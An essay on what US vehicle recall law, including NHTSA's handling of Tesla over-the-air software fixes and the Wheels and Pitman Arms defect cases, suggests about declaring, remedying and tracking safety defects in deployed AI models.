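# Recalls for deployed AI models: lessons from software-defined vehicles

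## How vehicle recalls and AI model updates work

A vehicle recall is the legal process in which a carmaker declares a safety defect, tells the regulator and the owners, and fixes the fault free of charge. Many recalled cars still go back to a workshop, but the process doesn't require it. The carmaker can often fix a software fault with a wireless update while the car is parked at the owner's home.

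Companies that run large AI models also correct faults by changing software remotely, but mostly without the procedure that carmakers must follow. A carmaker has to decide whether a fault affects safety. If it does, the company has deadlines for reporting the fault, publicly describing the remedy and counting the cars that have received it. Whether AI models need a similar procedure depends on how well this one works for cars and how much a model resembles a car.

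### The steps of a US recall

No US authority checks a new car before it goes on sale. Under self-certification, the maker declares that its vehicles meet the federal safety standards and puts a label saying so on or beside the driver's door. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) enforces vehicle safety and recall law. Rice (1992), then its chief counsel, explained in a letter that the agency has no authority to test or approve vehicles before sale, so it has no proof that any given car complies. It tests some vehicles after they go on sale and investigates alleged defects.

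The European Union uses type approval, in which an authority verifies that a vehicle complies before the maker may market it (ETSC, *Comparative Overview EU-US Vehicle Standards*). The American system relies more on action after sale, and therefore on recalls.

Under section 30118 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, *Notification of defects and noncompliance*, a vehicle maker must notify NHTSA, owners and dealers once it "decides in good faith" that a vehicle has a safety defect or does not comply with a federal safety standard. NHTSA's booklet for car owners, *Motor Vehicle Safety Defects and Recalls*, describes a safety defect as a problem that poses an unreasonable risk to safety and may exist in a group of vehicles of the same design or from the same maker. For example, a steering part that snaps is a safety defect, but a broken air conditioner is not. The duty also covers software, as NHTSA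 tells drivers in a consumer alert.

Makers start most recalls before NHTSA gets involved. If a maker refuses, the agency can publish an initial decision, hear from the maker and anyone else with an interest, and then order a recall. The maker may fight the order in federal court, where the agency carries the burden of proof. A maker can also ask for an exemption by arguing that the fault is inconsequential to safety.

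The Code of Federal Regulations' *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020), usually called Part 573, gives a maker five working days to file a report with NHTSA after deciding that its vehicles have a safety defect or noncompliance. The five days run from that decision, not from the first sign of trouble, so a maker can investigate for weeks and still file on time. The first version of the Part 573 report need only identify the maker, the vehicles covered, the problem and the risk. The maker adds the rest as it confirms it, including the number of vehicles, the estimated share that have the fault, and the plan for the remedy. For a defect, it must also give a chronology of the events behind its decision, including the warranty claims and field reports it received. For a noncompliance, it gives the test results.

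The Code of Federal Regulations' *Defect and Noncompliance Notification* (2022), or Part 577, then gives the manufacturer 60 days from the filing to send a first-class letter to every registered owner it can find through state records. The letter must describe the malfunction, the conditions that cause it, the risk, any precautions to take in the meantime and the free remedy. It may not imply that the defect doesn't exist. If no remedy is ready, the manufacturer must still send the letter and follow up with a second one later. In 2015, Congress told NHTSA to add electronic notices within 270 days, but in January 2025 the agency was still only proposing them, in *Updated Means of Providing Recall Notification* (2025).

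The U.S. Code lets the maker choose whether to repair the vehicle, replace it, or refund the price less depreciation. The remedy is free unless the first buyer bought the car more than 15 years before the recall notice. If the maker chooses repair but doesn't repair the car adequately within a reasonable time, it must replace the car or give the refund. Failure to repair it adequately within 60 days after the owner brings it in is prima facie evidence that the maker has taken too long. Dealers may not deliver a new car under recall until it is fixed.

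Remedies often come quickly, but the biggest recalls tend to take longer. NHTSA's *2025 Annual Recalls Report* (2026) found that 79% of vehicle recalls from 2021 to 2025 had a final remedy within two months, but those recalls covered only 53% of the recalled vehicles.

The maker then reports on progress for about five years. The 2020 edition of Part 573 requires six quarterly reports, but in 2021 Congress raised the number to eight and added three annual reports after them. FindLaw's *Notification of defects and noncompliance* reproduces the subsection. Each quarterly report gives running totals of vehicles repaired, vehicles inspected and found to need no repair, and vehicles out of reach because of export, theft or scrapping. The maker also keeps a list of every affected car by vehicle identification number, with the status of its remedy. NHTSA publishes the completion rate, the share of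 recalled vehicles that have received the remedy, and can order further letters if too few owners respond. It separately monitors remedy adequacy, since a fix can reach every car and still not remove the defect.

### When the repair is software

A software-defined vehicle is one whose functions depend largely on software that the maker can change after sale. This software runs the camera display and the driver-assistance features, and often manages the battery or brakes.

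An over-the-air update delivers that version without a workshop visit. The maker builds and tests the new software, signs it cryptographically so that the car can confirm where it came from, and puts it on a server. The car downloads the package over a mobile connection or Wi-Fi and checks the signature. It then installs the new code on the relevant computers, usually while parked and often only after the owner accepts, and sends its version number back to the maker. Makers commonly release an update to a small part of the fleet first, then to more cars if nothing goes wrong.

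Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V283* (2026) shows the legal and technical steps of a recall happening in parallel. On some cars, the rear camera image could stay blank for up to 11 seconds after the car powered up. This violated a federal rear visibility standard, so the recall was for noncompliance rather than a safety defect, though the procedure is nearly the same for both.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Legal deadline |
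|---|---|---|
| 10 April | Tesla's engineers learn of the fault in an engineering car running version 2026.8.6, and Tesla halts the release | None fixed |
| 11 April | Tesla begins sending out version 2026.8.6.1, which corrects the delay | None fixed |
| 13–24 April | Engineers work out which customers' cars the fault could affect | None fixed |
| 27 April | Tesla determines that the cars break the standard | The five-working-day clock starts |
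| 4 May | Tesla files its Part 573 report | Fifth working day |
| 3 July | Planned date for letters to owners | Sixtieth day after filing |

Tesla began the repair 16 days before it formally decided to recall the cars and 83 days before it planned to send letters to owners. In an amended report of 21 May, Tesla said that more than 99.92% of the 218,868 cars had already loaded the fix, which leaves at most about 175 without it. In its letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, Tesla asks them to check the version number on the touchscreen and, if it is too old, to accept the pending update, which takes less than five minutes to install. Some people object to calling a repair like this a "recall", but Smith, in *Over-the-air updates and regulatory recalls*, defends the word wherever the update fixes a safety problem.

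Every car in the recalled group had left the factory by 3 January 2024, and one dates from late 2017, but the fault arrived with an update in 2026. It was a regression, a fault that an update introduces into something that worked before. The affected cars shared a hardware generation and had all run the same software version. Recall law developed to deal with parts that were defective from the start or wore out badly. It can evidently also handle a fault that the maker introduces through an update years after selling the car, which is much closer to what happens with AI models.

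### What a deployed model consists of

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The developer runs it as a set of parts and can change each one separately, although it looks like a single product to users.

The core of a model is its trained weights, a large set of numbers, fixed during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Changing them means further training and fresh testing, and can alter behaviour that nobody meant to change. By custom, developers usually give new weights a new name or date, but not always. For example, OpenAI replaced the model behind the name GPT-4o in ChatGPT several times in 2024 and 2025.

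The system prompt is a layer above the weights. It is text that the model receives before the user's words, and it sets the model's role, tone and limits. A developer can rewrite it in minutes. Anthropic has published the system prompts of its consumer apps since 2024, but many companies keep theirs private. A business that builds a product on another company's model normally writes its own system prompt.

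Input and output filters are separate programs, often smaller AI models, that screen what the user sends and what the model produces. Developers can retrain them or change the threshold for blocking content, but they seldom announce such changes in detail, partly because the details would help people get around the filters.

Many services also have a router that decides which of several models answers each request. OpenAI built one into ChatGPT with GPT-5 in August 2025. A new routing rule can send the same question to a different model without changing the model name users see.

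The model may also be connected to tools such as web search, code execution, a user's files or email, and other companies' services. These can change without the developer doing anything, because someone else operates them.

Weights generally change least often and with the most notice. Prompts, filters, routing and tools change more often, frequently without notice to users. These differences complicate the idea of a remedy. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice about drug doses. The developer could retrain it, add a line to the system prompt, block such answers with a filter, send medical questions to another model, or connect a reference database. Any of these might remove the bad answer from the developer's own app, but a line in that app's system prompt does nothing for a hospital software company that uses the same weights with its own prompt. All five are patches, meaning changes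 intended to correct a deployed model's behaviour, but they reach different people.

A car owner can also tell from the software version number whether the car has the remedy, which is in version 2026.8.6.1 but not 2026.8.6. Users of an AI model have no comparable number that covers the whole system. Businesses that connect to a model through an API can often choose a dated version, which normally keeps the weights the same, but the filters around them can still change.

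### Hosted and open-weight models

Which copies of a model a patch can reach depends on where the weights are stored. A hosted model runs on servers that its developer or a cloud partner controls. Users send requests and receive answers but never hold the model itself, so the developer can change it centrally. Several versions may still be in service at once, because business customers often stay on an older one until the developer retires it.

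An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, such as Meta's Llama models. The developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it, and there is no registry of who has a copy. People copy the weights, retrain them and pass on the results, and they can leave out any filters the developer recommended.

Part 573 applies to vehicles that have gone "beyond the direct control of the manufacturer". A hosted model stays under its developer's control, so the developer can fix it easily, and outsiders may never learn of the fix. An open-weight model leaves the developer's control on the day of release. It resembles a car sold before wireless updates, although the carmaker, unlike the model's developer, could get the owner's address from the state.

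### Counting cars and counting conversations

A car has a bounded purpose, carrying people and goods along roads, so regulators can write down much of what it must do. For example, the rear-visibility standard requires the camera image to appear within two seconds of the start of reversing, which a tester can check with a stopwatch. A general-purpose model drafts contracts, tutors children, writes software and answers medical questions, and the same output can be right in one use and harmful in another. A toxicologist needs a frank account of lethal doses, for instance, but the model must not give one to a suicidal teenager. Nobody can list every use in advance, so a fault in a model often has to be defined together with the setting in which it appears.

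Faults in hosted models also have to be counted differently from faults in vehicles. Part 573 requires a manufacturer to report how many vehicles the recall covers and what share of them have the fault, and Tesla could report 218,868 and 100%. A regulator would learn almost nothing from the number of copies of a hosted model on the developer's servers. Exposure is measured in conversations, or in agent runs, where the model uses tools to work through a task over many steps. The model can also answer the same request well one time and badly the next, so the fault has a rate. If a model has 100 million conversations a day and goes wrong in one of every 10,000 (round numbers, for illustration), it goes wrong 10,000 times a day, but a tester who tries it a few hundred times will probably not see the fault.

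This is partly true of car software too. All 218,868 Teslas counted as faulty, but the fault only mattered when a driver shifted into reverse within seconds of the car powering up. Tesla found only 27 warranty claims and two field reports that might relate to it. Tesla, however, knew which cars to count. Agent runs are even harder to add up, because one may last a few seconds and another may spend hours changing files on a company's network. Replacing the model corrects later runs but doesn't restore the files that earlier runs changed.

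## Deciding that a fault is a safety defect

A carmaker's five-day deadline for reporting a safety defect starts only when the company decides that a defect exists. Someone first has to judge whether a few complaints or crashes amount to one. NHTSA collects its own evidence so that it doesn't have to wait for the carmaker to decide. If the carmaker disagrees with NHTSA, the agency has to meet a legal test that a federal appeals court developed in the 1970s in cases about truck wheels and Cadillac steering.

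### Where the warnings come from

Drivers can complain to NHTSA about their own cars, and anyone can file a defect petition asking the agency to investigate. Carmakers also send quarterly early warning reports, which include claims over deaths and injuries.

NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* show that the early warning reports work poorly for driver-assistance software. The reports don't identify which cars have the software. A maker can leave out a fatal crash unless somebody has already alleged a defect, and because the reports are quarterly, they often come too late to investigate the crash properly.

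NHTSA introduced its Standing General Order in 2021 to get this information sooner. The current version, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), covers driver assistance that steers and controls speed under the driver's supervision, as well as automated systems that do all the driving. A company must report a crash within five calendar days if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, injured or otherwise involved a struck pedestrian or cyclist, or set off an airbag. The five days start when the company hears of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit. The company must report even if it hasn't verified the account or doesn't think its software was to blame. Fines run up to $27,874 per violation per day, and up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

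Earlier versions gave companies only one day to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA relaxed the deadline partly because its staff often didn't follow up for several days. Companies sometimes labelled driver assistance as automated driving, or the reverse, and NHTSA is still working with them to correct the records.

Software can be dangerous without causing a crash, and the General Order doesn't cover those cases. In September 2026 a petitioner asked NHTSA to investigate Tesla's robotaxis for speeding through active school zones, and sent links to three videos. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four incidents and no crashes among about 1,000 vehicles. The agency opened a file to decide whether to grant the petition.

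### From a first look to a recall order

When the reports look serious enough, NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation, in which it asks the maker for records and checks whether the incidents share a fault. Many cases end at this stage. In July 2026, for example, the agency closed a 2022 evaluation of 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). The agency has also closed cases without a recall after the maker sent out an update.

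If the concern remains, NHTSA upgrades the case to an engineering analysis, in which its staff study the crashes more closely and may test vehicles. FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* (2026), citing Reuters, calls this stage a requirement before a recall. The requirement applies only to recalls NHTSA wants to force, since a maker can start one at any time. After the analysis, the agency can ask the maker for a recall and, if the maker refuses, begin the formal process for ordering one.

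Few cases get that far, because the maker usually gives in first. The investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, which keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance, reached the engineering stage in June 2022. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) reports that staff reviewed 956 crashes and set aside 489 because there was too little data, the other driver was at fault, Autopilot was off, or the crash was unrelated to the investigation. In 211 of the remaining 467, a Tesla ran into something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least hit less hard. In another 111, the car left the road after the driver accidentally switched off Autopilot's steering, and in 145 it left the road on a slippery surface.

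The agency also compared Autopilot with other makers' systems and concluded that Autopilot encouraged drivers to trust it while doing too little to keep them attentive. NHTSA discussed these findings with Tesla in late 2023, and on 12 December Tesla filed a recall without being ordered to. The investigators would have had a much weaker case without the General Order. Of the 467 crashes, 421 appeared in General Order reports or the press, but only 12 appeared in owners' complaints and 10 in early warning reports of deaths and injuries. Some crashes appeared in more than one of these sources.

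### The legal test for a defect

The leading case on what counts as a defect is *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), usually called Wheels, decided by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. GM had sold about 200,000 pickup trucks with a type of wheel that sometimes failed, and it blamed the failures on owners overloading the trucks, often with heavy camper bodies.

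The court held that a vehicle is defective when it suffers "a significant number of failures in normal operation", and that normal operation includes misuse the maker could reasonably foresee. Failures from ordinary age and wear don't count. The court rejected the government's argument that a large number of failures proved a defect whatever had caused them. It also rejected GM's argument that only failures in vehicles loaded within its weight limits should count.

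A "significant" number of failures has to be more than trivial, but it needn't be a substantial percentage of the parts made. A court should look at the failure rate, the rates for comparable parts, and how much the safety of the vehicle depends on the part. In Wheels, the government had statements from 160 owners reporting 436 failures out of 810,000 wheels, or about one in 1,900. A statistician projected that the government could have found 1,503 failures by contacting every owner known to have reported one. The court readily held that the number of failures was significant.

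The government doesn't have to explain why the part failed. Once it shows enough failures and rules out age and wear, the court presumes that the failures happened in ordinary use. The maker can then try to prove that owners abused the vehicle in ways nobody could have foreseen. The court sent Wheels back for trial on this point because some of the government's witnesses had overloaded their trucks.

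GM could not easily argue that the overloading was unforeseeable. Its lawyer had told the agency that "everybody knows that trucks are overloaded on occasion". The plate on each truck also gave a maximum weight of 7,500 pounds, although trucks with these wheels could safely weigh only 5,500 to 6,700. The court thought that even substantial overloading might count as ordinary in those circumstances. Loading a truck to 12,000 pounds would not, although a few owners might well do it. GM's letters warning owners about overloading were no defence either, because GM never admitted in them that the wheels had a defect.

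A defect also has to make the vehicle unreasonably dangerous. That was the issue in the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1977), known as Pitman Arms after a steering part in 1959 and 1960 Cadillacs. GM had sold 26,424 replacement arms for those two model years, about six times as many as for the two years before or the two after. When the part broke, the driver could not steer. GM accepted that the part was defective but argued that it almost always broke during parking and slow turns, when losing the steering did little harm.

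GM backed this up with a calculation. Its files contained 64 confirmed failures, two of which had led to minor accidents, so its expert put the chance of an accident at two in 64 per failure. He used Texas police data on low-speed accidents to estimate the likely injuries, then multiplied by the roughly 250 failures he expected in the cars still on the road. He predicted about one serious injury, one lesser injury and a less than 1% chance of a death.

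The majority ruled against GM in a few sentences, finding that the replacement sales, the failures on the road and the loss of control were enough to show an unreasonable risk. Judge Leventhal, who had written the Wheels opinion, dissented in part, because he thought a maker should be allowed to prove that a defect was harmless. But he didn't think GM had done so, since the sales figures pointed to thousands of failures and GM had offered no evidence that the 64 in its files were typical.

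Both cases involved broken parts that could be counted. In the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. General Motors (X-Car Lockup)* (1988), the government claimed that the rear brakes of some GM cars locked too early and made them skid. But any car can skid, and no part had broken. The court called this "a starkly different situation", and the government lost. This makes the test hard to apply to software, which often fails without anything breaking.

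### What NHTSA says about software

NHTSA (2016) applied these rulings to software in an enforcement bulletin on automated safety technologies. The bulletin has no legal force, but it shows how the agency interprets its powers. NHTSA treats software, including updates installed after sale, as motor vehicle equipment, so an update that creates an unreasonable risk is a defect that requires a recall. Failing to provide a needed security update can also be a defect.

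Under the bulletin, the agency can establish a defect in two ways. If nobody knows the cause, it relies on the record of failures, as in Wheels. If engineers know the cause, the software doesn't need to have failed on the road. For example, code that will disable the brakes under certain conditions is a defect as soon as someone finds it.

To decide whether the risk is unreasonable, NHTSA considers which system is involved, how likely and frequent the hazard is, and how badly it could hurt someone. A low frequency matters less when the potential harm is severe. For this point, the bulletin relies on a 1977 case about GM carburettors that could start engine fires, in which the D.C. Circuit thought even an "exceedingly small" number of injuries was unreasonably large. The agency also cites Pitman Arms for the idea that a systematic defect is unreasonable on its face. That passage comes from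 Leventhal's partial dissent, but the agency doesn't mention that there.

Foreseeable misuse matters even more for automation than it did for truck wheels. The bulletin's example is a system that lets drivers hand over control but doesn't account for a distracted driver who suddenly has to take it back. NHTSA reached much the same conclusion about Autopilot seven years later.

### Full Self-Driving in poor visibility

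The investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, shows how hard the test is to apply when the product keeps changing. FSD steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver watches the road. In mid-2021 Tesla began dropping radar and relying on cameras alone. It also sent cars a software update with a "degradation detection system", meant to detect when glare, fog or dust has impaired the cameras and warn the driver.

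On 28 November 2023, a Tesla using FSD was involved in a fatal crash in poor visibility. Tesla filed its General Order report on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detection system the next day. The reporting period starts when a company learns of a crash, so the seven-month gap doesn't prove that Tesla reported late.

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, in October 2024 after four such reports. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026), which closed that stage, counts nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA did not learn of any of them from an owner's complaint or an early warning report. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system failed to detect that the cameras were impaired or warned the driver only immediately before impact.

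Tesla's own analysis was that the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. NHTSA didn't know when Tesla had sent the update out or which cars had it. The agency also thought crashes could have been under-reported for part of the period, because Tesla said that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying FSD crashes consistently.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, and widened it from 2.4 million vehicles to 3.2 million. In the opening summary, NHTSA added six more recent incidents to examine and raised the concern that the detection system fails both before and after the update.

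Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles is about one in 356,000, far below the rate in Wheels. But most of those cars seldom, if ever, used FSD in fog or glare. A more useful figure would be crashes per mile driven with FSD on in poor visibility, which nobody outside Tesla can calculate. A fatal crash also counts for more than a cracked wheel found in the driveway. Nine crashes could be enough to establish a defect, but NHTSA doesn't yet have the figures to show it.

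NHTSA asked for many of them on 2 July 2026 in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). It wants the miles driven each month in each driving mode and the number of times the detection system was right and wrong. For every relevant update, Tesla has to state the reduction in crashes it expected, the reduction it got, and whether it will file a recall. NHTSA also asks about a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. If those changes made drivers slower to react, the update may have made the defect worse.

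Tesla often uses "regressions" as a measure of performance in its internal documents, and NHTSA asks how the company defines the term and whether the definition has changed. A company that counts only large drops in an overall score will find fewer regressions than one that counts every situation the old version handled better. For example, an update that improved FSD on average but made it worse at spotting fog would be a regression only under the second definition.

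The letter also quotes Tesla's advertising, including Elon Musk's statement that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". As with the weight plate in Wheels, if Tesla tells drivers that FSD works in bad weather, it can hardly call them reckless for using it then. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, and NHTSA appears to have announced no outcome by early December.

### Defects in a general-purpose model

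Every AI model makes some mistakes, so a single bad answer can't be enough to show a defect. In this respect, a bad answer is more like a car skidding than a wheel breaking. It is hard to say what evidence would be enough.

Suppose parents ask a popular model how much liquid painkiller to give a child. The model occasionally confuses two strengths of the medicine and recommends three times the right dose. The figures below are invented.

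| Step | Rate | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about children's doses | – | 400,000 a day |
| Model recommends a triple dose | 1 in 20,000 answers | 20 a day |
| Parent follows the advice without checking the bottle | 1 in 10 | 2 a day |
| Child needs hospital treatment | 1 in 100 | About 7 a year |

A regulator could set a fixed standard, such as a maximum error rate for dosing answers, much as the rear-visibility rule sets a time limit for the camera image. Suppose the limit is one dangerous answer in 10,000. The model's rate is half that, so it complies, but seven children a year still go to hospital. The same model would fail if the limit were one in 100,000. A fixed standard quickly settles whether a fault is a defect, but only because someone has already decided how many injuries to accept.

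Testing against such a limit is feasible. A tester could ask 200,000 dosing questions and allow up to 12 dangerous answers. The model in the example would pass about 79% of the time, and a model with an error rate exactly at the limit would pass about 4% of the time. The bigger weakness is that somebody has to anticipate the failure. NHTSA traditionally waits until a technology is developed and proven before writing a standard for it, and uses its power over defects in the meantime. A regulator might reasonably set error limits for answers about children's medicines, but it couldn't do so for everything people ask a model.

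**The developer's own rules.** Some developers publish rules for how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company reorganised in October 2026 around broad values such as honesty and minimising harm. A triple dose would clearly break rules like these, so the developer can't say that the model was working as intended. Published rules also cover far more situations than a regulator's could.

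A developer's rules for its model don't normally specify how often the model may break them. An unwanted joke might break the rules as often as the painkiller error does, 20 times a day, without endangering anybody. The developer can also rewrite the rules. If breaking them were the legal test, a company with strict rules would have more defects than a careless company with vague ones, and every company's lawyers would prefer vague rules. GM wanted a similar test in Wheels, where its own weight limits would have determined which failures counted, and the court was right to reject it.

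One error in 20,000 answers is rare, but it produces 7,300 triple doses a year, which is not a trivial number under the test from Wheels and Pitman Arms, and the harm can be serious. The errors are also systematic, since they come from one recognisable confusion. Parents who don't check the bottle are as foreseeable as owners who overload their trucks, so telling them to consult a doctor wouldn't excuse the developer. I would call this an unreasonable risk and therefore a defect, and I think most courts applying the car test would too.

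The numbers are hard to get because the developer has the conversations but doesn't know which children fell ill. The hospital that treats them may never learn that a model suggested the dose. GM had the same gap in its files, with 64 confirmed failures out of thousands. A developer could also argue that parents would make more mistakes without the model. A regulator would need a comparison, perhaps with the label on the bottle or with rival models. The developer's argument is hard to accept if a competitor makes the same error only once in 200,000 answers.

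The remedy can also do harm. A model that refuses every dosing question will never recommend a triple dose, but it also won't help a parent who needs dosing advice in the middle of the night. The court in Wheels read "unreasonable" as a common-sense balance between safety and cost, and NHTSA raises a similar trade-off in its July letter by asking whether Tesla's efforts to reduce false braking made FSD miss more real hazards.

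Deliberate misuse is harder to classify. Developers know that some users will try to trick a model into giving dangerous instructions, so in one sense all such tricks are foreseeable. Wheels suggests looking at what users commonly do rather than what somebody might conceivably do. A trick that takes an expert weeks to find is closer to the 12,000-pound load. Once thousands of people are copying the trick from a website, it is ordinary misuse, and the developer should have to deal with it.

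In a footnote in Wheels, the D.C. Circuit observed that the same part might be defective in police cars but not in family cars, because the police drive differently. Similarly, the painkiller error could be a safety defect in a parenting app but irrelevant in a coding tool, even if both run on the same weights. The declaration would therefore have to name the uses it covers as well as the model.

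Unreasonable risk is the best general test of the three, because it can cover failures that nobody predicted and accounts for how much harm they do. Fixed limits still suit the few dangers that a regulator can define and measure in advance, and breaking a developer's published rules is good evidence that a behaviour is a fault. NHTSA's shortcut for known causes would also work for some parts of an AI system. If an engineer finds a mistaken dose in the system prompt, nobody needs to wait for a child to get ill. Faults in the weights seldom have such a clear explanation, so the decision would usually have to rest on the record of failures.

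### Letting the developer decide first

US law leaves the first decision to the carmaker, and there is a good case for treating AI developers the same way. They have the logs and test results, and they can act quickly, which matters because a hosted model could give many wrong doses during a long investigation. Tesla began fixing its blank rear cameras the day after its engineers learned of the fault, whereas NHTSA took 17 months to move the FSD case from the first stage to the second.

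The process takes even longer when a company won't make the decision itself and the agency has to force it. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader reported an accident involving GM's wheels in September 1968. The agency ordered GM to notify owners in November 1970, and the case was still unresolved in 1975, when the appeals court sent it back for trial.

A company has reasons to put off deciding that a fault is a safety defect, and the reporting deadline doesn't start running until it decides. According to Leventhal, GM knew early on that an unusual number of pitman arms were failing on its Cadillacs. It could have asked its dealers and customers what happened when the arms broke, but it relied on the lack of complaints instead. By the end of 1973, the Cadillacs had used up 96% of their service life, so a recall that late could protect very few people.

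The objection is stronger for AI. A car crash usually leaves a damaged car and often a police report, so NHTSA can learn of it without the maker's help. A conversation with a model leaves a record on the developer's servers, which outsiders can't search. Outsiders can test the model, but they can't tell how often a failure occurs in real use or whom it has hurt. A developer that doesn't look for a problem may therefore never have to decide whether it is a safety defect.

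The developer can reasonably be the first to decide whether a fault is a safety defect if it has to report incidents regardless of what it decides. The General Order works this way for cars, and some AI laws already set deadlines for reporting serious incidents. In the painkiller example, the developer would report the first hospital case it heard of, before it knew whether the model was at fault. The regulator could then ask the kinds of questions NHTSA asked Tesla, including how the developer counts failures and which kinds of misuse it planned for. Leventhal's view of the burden of proof is also worth adopting. A developer that says a known fault is harmless should have to support that with representative data, since having few complaints isn't enough.

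## When a software fix has to be declared as a recall

In September 2021, Tesla sent some of its cars a software update without filing a recall. The update helped Autopilot detect the flashing lights of emergency vehicles in the dark, so that a car with Autopilot on would alert the driver and change its speed. NHTSA had opened an investigation of Autopilot the month before. Teslas had struck first responders' vehicles 12 times, according to *Safety officials want to know why Tesla didn't issue a recall* (Morris, 2021).

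On 12 October, NHTSA (2021) wrote to Tesla that a manufacturer must file a recall notice whenever it sends an over-the-air update that mitigates a defect posing an unreasonable risk to safety. NHTSA based this duty on existing law, section 30118 and Part 573. Citing a 1987 court decision, it added that the five working days for filing start when the manufacturer "knew or should have known" of the defect. On that reading, a company can't extend the deadline by waiting to decide that a defect exists.

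NHTSA asked Tesla which incidents had prompted the update, which cars had received it, and what difference it would have made in the crashes under investigation. Tesla also had to say whether it would file a recall and, if not, give its technical or legal reasons. The investigation eventually led to the Autopilot recall of December 2023.

Most updates are not recalls. As Smith explains, a maker needs no recall to fix something unrelated to safety, or to improve a system that is already reasonably safe. The emergency-light update could be a recall or an ordinary improvement. Tesla could call it a new feature, since drivers are supposed to watch for fire engines themselves, while NHTSA could call it a repair to cars that kept hitting them. The code is the same either way, so whether the update required a recall depends on how dangerous the cars were before it.

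### The dispute over the word "recall"

Elon Musk has objected several times to calling these updates recalls. In September 2022, Tesla recalled 1.1 million cars because a closing window might pinch someone before it reversed. Musk called the terminology "outdated & inaccurate" and described the repair as "a tiny over-the-air software update", as quoted in InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Says NHTSA Needs To Stop Calling OTA Updates Recalls*. In February 2023, when Tesla recalled 362,758 cars whose FSD software could break speed limits or cross intersections unlawfully, he called the word "recall" "anachronistic and just flat wrong!" (Fortune, 2023).

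A small update can correct a serious fault. The FSD recall involved cars that might drive through an intersection unpredictably, and the danger to other road users did not depend on how easily Tesla could fix it. Musk does have a point about the ordinary meaning of "recall", because owners may think they have to take the car somewhere.

Manufacturers must start a recall for any repair that remedies an unreasonable risk, including a software update, according to an NHTSA statement quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla's software fixes, the NHTSA's status quo, and an impending need*. George Ball, a recall specialist at Indiana University, told the site that NHTSA would probably resist a term like "soft recall" because it implies less danger and would spare companies some scrutiny. Smith prefers "virtual recall", which at least makes it clear that owners can stay at home. A different name would do little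 harm if companies still had to make the same filing.

### What a filing adds to a silent fix

A driver whose car updates overnight usually can't tell a safety repair from a minor improvement. The public learns much more when the maker files a recall, as with Recall 24V-904, which covered only 25 cars.

The headlights and parking lamps on some 2024 Model X cars could flicker at certain temperatures, which broke a federal rule requiring them to burn steadily. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024) describes the fault and the risk, identifies the headlamp parts and software versions involved, and gives a dated history. On 12 August 2024, Tesla learned of the flicker on one undelivered car outside the United States. Four days later, before its engineers had found the cause, it began sending corrected software to cars worldwide "as a quality measure". The engineers later traced the flicker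 to a combination of temperature, a software fault and headlamps made close to the limits of their specification.

Tesla identified the 25 American cars on 24 October and decided on a recall on 22 November, according to its *Chronology of the Noncompliance Determination for SB-24-00-017*. It filed the recall on 2 December, 108 days after it began the repair. Without the filing, hardly anyone outside Tesla could have connected the August software with flickering headlights.

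The filing also brought continuing duties. In its acknowledgement, *Headlights May Flicker/FMVSS 108* (2024), NHTSA reminded Tesla to submit a draft owner letter and then the usual progress reports. But all 25 cars had installed the new software by 17 September, 76 days before the filing. In February 2025, Tesla (2025) told NHTSA that it would send no letters, because the law doesn't require one for a car that already has the remedy. The progress reports are timed from the owner letters, so without letters it is unclear when the reports should start.

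Little was lost in this case, because Tesla knew of no crashes and 15 warranty claims that might be related, and the owners had nothing left to do. With a more dangerous fault, however, someone who crashed before the update would want to know that the fault might have caused the crash. They could learn this from a letter, even one that arrived after the repair.

Makers often fix a fault before they file a recall. On about 18 December 2024, Tesla began correcting a short circuit that could occur as a car powered up, and it decided on a recall nine days later, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* for recall 25V-002. Waymo also updated its robotaxis before it filed a recall over their behaviour around school buses. This is the right order, since nobody should have to drive a faulty car while the maker completes a form. The maker must still file the form afterwards, because that is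 how the public learns of the fault.

### Two investigations that ended without a recall

In 2026 NHTSA closed two investigations of Tesla software after the company had sent out updates without filing a recall. One concerned cars that braked unexpectedly while adaptive cruise control, Autopilot or FSD was on. Typically, a car at highway speed with nothing ahead of it lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds, and the driver pressed the accelerator to override the braking.

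NHTSA opened this case, PE22002, in February 2022. Tesla sent out two updates aimed at the problem in February and March. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which closed the case on 29 June 2026, lists no crashes and about 25,900 reported incidents among 695,000 cars. That is roughly 37 reports per 1,000 cars, a far higher rate than in the GM wheel case. But reports had fallen to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. NHTSA cited a "low demonstrated hazard to drivers" when it closed the case.

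In October 2021, Tesla had declared a recall for a different kind of unexpected braking. According to Justia's *Tesla Model Y 2021*, a communication error could trigger the automatic emergency brake and make the car stop suddenly. The cars in PE22002 slowed but did not come to a complete stop.

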